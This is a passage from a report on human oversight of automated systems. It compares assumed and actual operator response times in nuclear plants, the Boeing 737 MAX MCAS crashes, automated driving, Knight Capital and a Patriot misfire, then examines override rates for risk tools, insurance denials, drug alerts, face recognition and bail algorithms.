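| Loss of condenser vacuum | 5 minutes | 6 minutes 27 seconds |
| Loss of off-site power | 10 minutes | 55 seconds |
| Relief valve failure | 10 minutes | 5 minutes 50 seconds |
| Fuel element damage | 20 minutes | 22 seconds |

The draft allowed more time for more severe faults, but severity did not explain how long the crews took. They acted quickly when the alarm was specific and the response was simple, even if the fault was serious. They were slower when they had to work out what was wrong, as with the tube leak, where they had to find which of four condensers was leaking. The result for condenser vacuum probably overstates the delay, because timing began at the malfunction, before there was much for the crew to notice.

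The limited data on omissions also suggested that crews left out a required action more than 5% of the time. These crews were working together in a simulator, so one operator alone in a real emergency might well do worse.

*Item B-17*, a record kept by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the assumptions behind a 1982 estimate of what more automation would achieve. Trained operators were assumed to fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful period just after a fault and once in 1,000 later on, which is still ten times as often as automatic controls, at about once in 10,000. The NRC admitted that the uncertainties in its analysis were very large.

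The NRC considered adopting the 1994 edition of the standard to decide which safety actions to automate. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised against this because it could not review the standard's technical basis, according to its *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements, reasoning that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had addressed it. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), includes methods for calculating and validating the times.

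Validation matters because a plant can time its operators on an easier task than the one they will face. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a case at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, where operators had to help switch the emergency cooling pumps to a different source of water after a leak. In 1996 the plant changed its procedures and assumed that operators would have a shorter time, 11.3 minutes, for the switch after a small leak. The hardest case was a valve failing to close automatically, which meant extra work for the operators. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the timed exercises left out the extra work. The NRC found that the plant lacked adequate evidence for the shorter time.

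### The seconds allowed for 737 MAX pilots

Boeing also tested pilots on an easier problem than the one pilots later faced. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

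*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down unnecessarily. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two angle sensors could activate it, even if the reading was false. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches and then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

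Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement, counter it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow a memorized procedure. According to CBS News, it expected them to respond in about four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that this expectation helped place the failure in the "major" category instead of a more severe one. More severe failures have to meet stricter safety requirements.

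Boeing had a warning in 2012 that four seconds might be too short. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quotes an email in which an employee wrote that "the reaction time was long" and asked whether to raise the risk rating. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. One pilot's result doesn't show how long pilots usually take, but it was a good reason to test more pilots.

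When Boeing tested pilots' reactions for its safety assessment, it made the stabilizer move as MCAS would. The pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop and a wheel in the cockpit turn. But a faulty angle sensor that activates MCAS also makes the control column shake, as a warning that the aircraft may be about to stall, and triggers alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing left these warnings out, so its pilots could respond to the moving stabilizer without first working out which of several apparent problems to deal with.

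### Two crews that did override MCAS

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty sensor. The captain's control column began to shake, and his instruments showed a different speed and altitude from the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots brought it back up. Over one period of about six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots countered each activation, but not fully the last few times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

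The pilots had noticed the movement and overridden it more than 20 times. A log of their overrides would have suggested that they were in control, but each override lasted only until the next activation. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports that, according to Indonesian investigators, Boeing had not considered repeated activations when it assessed possible failures.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After MCAS had activated several times, the captain used the cutout switches. He turned them back on, found that the problem returned, and switched them off again for the rest of the flight, and the aircraft landed safely. This crew showed that pilots could stop MCAS, but even they did not do so at the first activation, when Boeing had assumed pilots would.

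After the crash, the FAA ordered flight manual changes telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. It also estimated that 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds, according to the chair of a congressional committee quoted by AIN (2019). The FAA projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. A 99% success rate would be excellent for a caseworker, but a crew that fails to respond correctly might lose the aircraft.

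Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, and around 12 seconds after it started, the captain used the switches on his control wheel to start bringing the nose back up, although he may have been pulling on the control column before that. MCAS activated again, he countered it again, and the crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

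The pilots had found the right override, but the nose was still too low. The cutout switches disconnect both MCAS and the pilots' electric switches from the motor that moves the stabilizer. Unlike stopping a saw, stopping MCAS left the crew with a machine that was hard to control, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

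The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. The crews of the three flights each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed, but the board did not set out to judge them. In a statement, its chairman described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what the crews had experienced.

### What changed after the crashes

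GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports that Boeing redesigned MCAS to activate only if both angle sensors agree. The system now responds only once to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. These changes help more than faster pilot reactions would, because a single faulty sensor no longer creates an emergency.

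The redesign fixed one aircraft, but Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had been consistent with industry guidelines, according to The Jakarta Post (2019). The NTSB therefore made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers of all large airliners to consider every alert that a failure might set off, and the FAA to develop reliable ways of testing assumptions about pilots. It also called for cockpit systems that tell pilots which action to take first.

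In a December 2020 law on aircraft certification, Congress told the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes, and to make sure those assessments use realistic pilot response times. The law also set a deadline after which new airliners would need more modern alerting systems. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, and in 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

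Training changed too, and pilots now practise for an MCAS failure in a simulator. Boeing had fought hard to avoid a simulator training requirement for pilots who already flew the previous 737, because it would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2014 exchange about a pilot checklist. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 suggested presenting a technique for adjusting the stabilizer as a "very intuitive basic pilot skill". A colleague feared that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots and those who relied too much on automation, much as Bainbridge worried about plant operators. "Probably true," the chief pilot replied, but he felt bound by the training target.

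### Ten seconds to take back the wheel

Rules for automated cars give drivers more warning. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive on motorways and similar roads while the driver looks at something else. When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. The car has to keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum-risk manoeuvre", which usually means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, with exceptions for severe failures. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds.

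Ten seconds seems generous compared with the average driver's response time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a visual task. They were faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, so a driver who gets her first request in months may be slower than a typical participant.

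Some drivers also take much longer than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people took over from the automation in a simulator without any urgency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, but the nuclear crews showed a similar spread in simulated malfunctions. When a feedwater pump failed, a typical crew responded in about 10 seconds, but it took 54 seconds for 95% of crews to respond.

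Suppose 1% of drivers need more than 10 seconds, and a fleet issues a million takeover requests a year. The average driver would have plenty of time, but 10,000 responses a year would still be late. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why regulators need to know how long the slowest drivers take, as well as the average driver.

Under Regulation 157, the car stops by itself if the driver does not take over in time. This is a major advantage over the original design of MCAS, which had no safe fallback if the pilots were slow. But a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Speed is also a poor measure of the quality of a takeover, because a driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and then steer into a car she hasn't seen.

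### Drivers who must watch all the time

Most automated driving on public roads today is driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. The car may give no warning before it makes a mistake, so the driver has only as much time as the hazard allows.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether watching the road is enough to prevent a crash. They had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Most of them had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and reminders to pay attention did not prevent the crashes. Many of the drivers who crashed had expected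 the car to deal with the obstacle.

These drivers saw the hazard and had time to act, but they misjudged whether they needed to. A driver who trusts the car may wait slightly past the point where she would usually brake to see whether the car does, and by the time she is certain it won't, it may be too late. Longer warnings help people who are looking elsewhere, but they do less for someone who is already looking at the obstacle and expects the car to stop.

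The half hour of flawless driving was part of the experiment, and drivers may not have thought a garbage bag was worth braking for. The 28% figure also comes from a single surprise on a closed track, so it doesn't estimate how often drivers fail on public roads.

Investigators have found a similar pattern in real crashes. In an investigation closed in April 2024 (EA22-002), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) studied crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In 59 of the crashes it examined, an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard for at least five seconds before impact. In 19 of those, the hazard would have been visible for at least 10 seconds, which is the minimum notice in Regulation 157. In most of the crashes that NHTSA analysed, the driver braked or steered too late or not at all.

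NHTSA's figures cover only crashes, and a driver who brakes in time usually avoids one, so the figures don't measure how often Autopilot drivers step in successfully. Many of the drivers who crashed already had longer than the average takeover time in the experiments, so more time would not have been enough for them.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger reminders for drivers to pay attention. NHTSA then opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2025 it began investigating reports that Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, had run red lights and turned into oncoming traffic. One question was whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. A car that suddenly enters a junction against a red light may leave even an attentive driver almost no time.

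International rules for driver assistance focus on the driver's attention. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires these systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and eventually stop the car if the driver still doesn't respond. Like the vigilance device on a train, this monitoring offers little protection when an attentive driver expects the vehicle to brake, as those on the test track did.

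### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading software can do serious damage before a person reads the first alert. EU rules known as RTS 6 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange where they trade. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, and the monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The rules set no deadline for a person to respond to an alert.

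These rules came after Knight Capital, an American firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new software accidentally switched on. While handling 212 customer orders, that server sent out millions more, and Knight traded about 397 million shares in roughly 45 minutes.

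Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so an alert after five seconds would have come when it had lost less than $1 million. But Knight's difficulty was working out what was wrong. Before the market opened, its system sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error. The staff did not act on them because nobody had designed the emails as alerts. Once trading began, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old function there too and made the losses worse.

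With a kill function, Knight's staff could have cancelled unexecuted orders without first working out which server was at fault. But they would also have had to stop the faulty server, because it kept sending new orders that were executed almost at once. Another safeguard in RTS 6 suits this problem better. Firms must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat its strategy, and the system switches the algorithm off at that limit without waiting for a person. As with an emergency stop on a machine, a person controls the restart, in this case a designated employee.

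### A minute to decide whether to fire

The US Department of Defense sets no minimum time for human decisions about the use of force. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might satisfy it by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets.

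The directive is vague because the crew of a ship under attack from many missiles may not have time to approve each interception. It exempts some weapons that defend against such attacks from a special review by senior officials if an operator supervises them. It also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or request further instructions. Such a request resembles a takeover request, but the directive does not specify how long the operator has to answer.

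A human decision can add little when time is short. In March 2003, for example, a Patriot air-defence battery protecting forces in Kuwait during the invasion of Iraq detected a British Tornado aircraft returning to base. The battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the American crew fired, killing both airmen.

A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The software's criteria for recognizing such a missile were too broad, and the Tornado's electronic identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which made it harder to check the classification against other information. The crew had been trained to recognize threats but taught little about false alarms. They also believed a missile was heading toward them, so waiting seemed dangerous.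 According to the inquiry, if they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

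## How often do operators override in practice?

Override rates vary widely in operating records, which cover ordinary days as well as the failures that accident investigations examine. Spanish police officers changed about 5% of the scores from a domestic-violence risk tool, while doctors dismiss about 80% of warnings about drug interactions. Neither figure means much without knowing how often the software was wrong and how much effort it took to override it.

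### Job centres, police stations and prisons

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the scores to choose a profile, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on the internet and human rights. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2% of people were put in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III were less likely to get help, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be put there.

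Clerks could change a profile but very rarely did, despite widespread dissatisfaction with the system. *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that studies automated decisions, describes a government evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The government also kept the scoring rules secret, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains, so a clerk who suspected a mistake would have struggled to identify it.

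Some clerks may have intervened without changing a profile. One interview question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 set answers. A clerk who expected an unfair result could have picked a different answer before the software calculated anything, and a count of changed profiles would not include this. The government scrapped the system after Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court. The Commissioner mainly argued that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use.

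Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer enters her answers to a fixed series of questions, and the software rates her risk from none to extreme. Her protection depends on the rating, ranging from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the rating if they think she is in more danger, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

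Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* repeats the 95% figure and concludes that the decision is left to an algorithm. Eticas, a Spanish organization that audits algorithms, had to work from outside because the government never took up its offer of a free internal audit. Of the women it interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their risk score, so the rest couldn't tell the officer if it was too low.

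Still, the 95% figure doesn't show how many of the unchanged scores were wrong. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a killing that followed an underestimate, and reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system works. The figure is also old. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

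In Catalonia, about 750 prison staff a day use RisCanvi, software that estimates how likely inmates are to reoffend, to help decide whether to grant parole. It scores each inmate on 43 risk factors, such as education, history of violence and addiction, and as of 2022 it affected about 7,713 people, according to Euronews (2024). Staff make the final decision and can disagree with the software, but their evaluation matches its result in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

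Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar in Madrid, argues that VioGén and RisCanvi have led professionals to disregard their own judgement because of automation bias. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, is more positive. In his research, it was about as accurate as human experts, generally more lenient, and useful for making consistent decisions. If these findings are right, staff can reasonably agree with it most of the time. But if they would have been stricter on their own, their frequent agreement also suggests that the software is changing their minds.

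It is hard to say how often a risk score is wrong. Eticas cites a small study of Catalan prisoners released temporarily in 2010, in which 42.7% of those RisCanvi had rated as a medium or high risk for violence did not reoffend. Those ratings weren't necessarily mistakes, because a group in which more than half of the people reoffend is risky even though many of its members don't.

Prison staff have also fallen far behind with the assessments, which expire after six months. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), 79% of 7,302 Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, so staff had no current score to override. With such a backlog, staff probably have little time to question the scores they do produce.

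### Batch denials at Cigna

The Spanish and Polish figures don't show how long anyone spent on a case, but reporters obtained that information about Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses. If a test or treatment wasn't on the list for that diagnosis, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign.

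According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50.

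Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases. A doctor who stopped to open a file would have fallen behind. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors. The claims were typically for a few hundred dollars, and Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay such bills than to review them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million.

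Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. If that was right, patients did not appeal about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

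Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that because the reviews take place after treatment, nobody goes without care. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. According to Cigna, its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing a denial.

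If Cigna is right, its doctors were checking whether the software had applied the policy correctly. They could do that quickly, but it would not have helped van Terheyden, whose problem was the policy itself. To help him, a doctor would have had to consider whether the test made sense in his case. ProPublica's figures don't give an override rate because they cover only denials, leaving out any claims that the doctors decided to pay after the software had marked them for denial.

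Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge, Dale Drozd, dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. He let their claims for breach of Cigna's duties to plan members and for unfair competition proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) notes that Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. The unfair competition claim relies on a California law that requires a licensed physician to make that decision, so the case could settle whether a doctor who signs a batch of denials has made it for each patient.

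One plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two named in the case (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that they should also represent other patients (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Other patients are suing Cigna in Connecticut over the same system.

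### Why doctors dismiss most drug warnings

Doctors who prescribe drugs override their software far more often than the doctors who signed Cigna's denials did. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts from prescribing software. Little seems to have changed since. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The 2025 review had not yet been peer-reviewed.

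Many of the alerts are clinically irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a hospital whose software produced 39,286 alerts between August 2019 and June 2020. Reviewers checked 382 of them against patients' records and found that only 28, or 7.3%, were relevant. They had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

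Even when an alert is relevant, overriding it may be the right thing to do. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors most often said they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Others said that there was no reasonable alternative or that the allergy record was wrong. Some of these doctors were taking the alert seriously. A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs and orders the recommended blood tests has followed the software's advice, but the computer logs an override. The stated reason doesn't prove that the override was appropriate, since a doctor may choose "will monitor" just because it is the fastest way to close the window.

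Researchers have had pharmacists or doctors review patients' records to judge whether overrides were appropriate, and the results vary widely. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. Overrides of allergy warnings were usually appropriate (63.4% or more), but for drug interaction warnings the figures ranged from 0% to 95%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with between 3.2% and over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate.

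Reviewers within the same study mostly agreed with each other, so careless judging doesn't explain the spread. Hospitals use different alerts for different patients, and each research team wrote its own criteria. A hospital therefore can't use a figure from another hospital's study to judge whether its own doctors are dismissing the right alerts.

Removing unimportant alerts seems to reduce overrides somewhat. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened out some unimportant interaction alerts. From 2009 to 2011, doctors there overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts, well below the pooled average. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The share of inappropriate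 overrides may have been different among prescribers who overrode less often.

Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at adverse drug effects in patients, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

It is also unclear how many inappropriate overrides are due to alert fatigue. Ray et al. (2026) examined earlier reviews and found that researchers lack clear criteria for identifying alert fatigue. Newton et al. (2026) interviewed junior hospital doctors and recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as counting dismissed alerts, because fatigue has several causes and each needs its own remedy.

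### Face recognition on London streets

Researchers can rarely find out quickly whether an operator was right to accept an output. London's Metropolitan Police could when it tested live face recognition, because officers checked the identity of the people they stopped. Cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. When the software found a match, officers in a control room compared the two pictures and decided whether to have the person stopped. Fussey and Murray observed the last six of the force's ten trials, between June 2018 and February 2019, for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019).

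They analysed 42 matches:

| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Officers therefore overrode 38% of the matches, a high rate compared with VioGén's. Yet 14 of the 22 people they stopped, or 64%, were not the person on the watchlist. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers caught 16 of 30 wrong matches, or 53%. The actual rate may be lower, because nobody checked the identity of the people they let go. In one case, the control room rejected a match, officers on the street stopped the person anyway, and the match turned out to be right.

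Some of the errors were easy to catch, such as two matches to someone of the wrong gender and one to someone of a different ethnicity. But officers did not reject any matches until midway through the third trial that Fussey and Murray observed. In the first two, both at a shopping centre in Stratford, officers acted on five matches, all of them wrong. At a briefing for one of those trials, an officer had described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. From the third trial on, officers rejected 16 of 37 matches, and just under half of the people they stopped had been matched correctly.

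Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Control-room officers often had only moments before a person disappeared into the crowd, so they sometimes radioed out a description while still deciding whether the match was credible. Every time they did this, officers on the street tried to stop the person. During the last trial, the team adopted a policy of intervening whenever the control room was split. Street officers also received the matches on handheld devices, as a second check meant to protect people from wrongful stops. They frequently overruled decisions not to intervene but never overruled a decision to stop someone, so the check led to more stops.

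*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings, although the force had turned down the chance to respond to a draft. The headline figure of 81% inaccuracy deserves some scepticism because it counts as wrong every match that officers did not confirm, including the 16 they rejected and the four people they lost. The 64% error rate among people they stopped is better evidence, though it is based on only 22 stops. Both figures also depend on the software and on how similar two faces had to be to trigger an alert, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of later systems.

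### Comparing the rates

The cases differ in what the operator has to do to accept the software's output.

| System | Share overridden | Share of outputs that were wrong | Easiest thing for the operator to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre profiles | Very small | Unknown | Keep the profile |
| VioGén | About 5% | Unknown | Keep the score |
| RisCanvi | Small | Hard to define | Keep the rating |
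| Cigna's PXDX | Unknown | Unknown | Sign the batch |
| Drug-interaction alerts | About 80% | Varies widely by hospital | Dismiss the alert |
| London face recognition | 38% | At least 33% | Let the stop go ahead |

Most of these operators usually did the easiest thing. A police officer who keeps a VioGén score can move on to the next step, while one who raises it has to decide that the software is wrong and then arrange more protection. A doctor who accepts a drug alert has to find a different drug, while overriding the alert takes a click. The same preference for avoiding extra work could explain both the police officers' 5% override rate and the doctors' 80%.

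Careful operators would rarely override software that is rarely wrong, so a low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. But it does limit the share of errors that operators can have caught. If they override a share r of outputs and a share e are wrong, they can have caught at most r/e of the errors, because each catch is an override. If VioGén's score was too low for 20% of women, for example, officers who changed 5% of scores could have caught at most a quarter of those errors. If it was too low for only 5%, they could have caught all of them or none, like the two offices with identical override rates described earlier.

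A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either. If doctors dismiss 80% of alerts and only 60% are unhelpful, at least 20% of all alerts are useful ones that doctors dismissed. When nearly all alerts are unhelpful, even the share of overrides that reviewers judge appropriate is a poor measure of how carefully doctors review them. A doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts in the hospital study unread would have ignored 28 relevant warnings, but about 93% of her overrides would still have been of irrelevant alerts.

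The London officers had an advantage over most of the others, because an identity check told them within minutes whether a match they had acted on was right. That may be partly why they began to reject matches after six of their first seven stops turned out to be wrong. A Cigna doctor would learn of a mistaken denial only if the patient appealed, and Cigna expected 95% of patients not to.

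## When people override, are they right?

It is hard to judge whether an override was right because usually nobody knows what would have happened if the operator had accepted the output. Researchers have worked around this, mostly by studying American bail hearings, and the results are mixed. In one city, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. But in Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers often decided correctly when a glitch gave them the wrong risk score.

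### The missing outcome

After an arrest, a judge has to decide whether to release the defendant until the trial or keep him in jail, often by setting bail that he can't afford. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. If the software recommends release but the judge detains him, the override was a mistake if he would have come to court and not been arrested again. Nobody will find out whether he would have, because he is in jail.

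Judges can learn that a released defendant has committed a crime, but not whether a detained defendant would have. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, points out that lenders have the same problem. A bank learns when a borrower defaults, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. People therefore learn from experience about only one kind of error, which may push them toward harsh decisions.

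Researchers can't tell how detained defendants would have behaved by studying released defendants with the same scores. If judges detain the people who seem most dangerous, this comparison will make the detained group look safer than it is.

In some courts, defendants get whichever judge happens to be on duty, so all the judges see a similar mix of people. If one judge releases nearly everyone, researchers can use her cases to estimate roughly what would have happened to the people stricter judges detained if they had been released.

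### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The software gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for people with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

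A strict judge may see little misconduct because she releases few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

That 80% would include some people the judge had detained, so the researchers could not observe how all of them would have behaved if released. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants she released, then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for groups of defendants below different risk scores. For all defendants together, they estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the court had detained nobody.

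The judges detained 17% of defendants, yet the rate among those they released was 15.9%, no better than the estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. That estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the detained defendants may have been somewhat riskier than the others. But the judges as a group were clearly not very good at identifying risky defendants.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% figure has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

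The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case the judges who seemed worse were pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violence even if more people missed court dates. By this measure, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among people who posed the same risk.

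### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not have identified them from override rates alone. They also overrode it for defendants who looked similar in the data. On average, they had no more years of experience than the other judges. Police work was the only background that clearly mattered, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

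The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Besides the risk scores, each judge's report described the charges and sometimes included an official's warning about, for example, mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

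The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of risk, and too little to the warnings in the report. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

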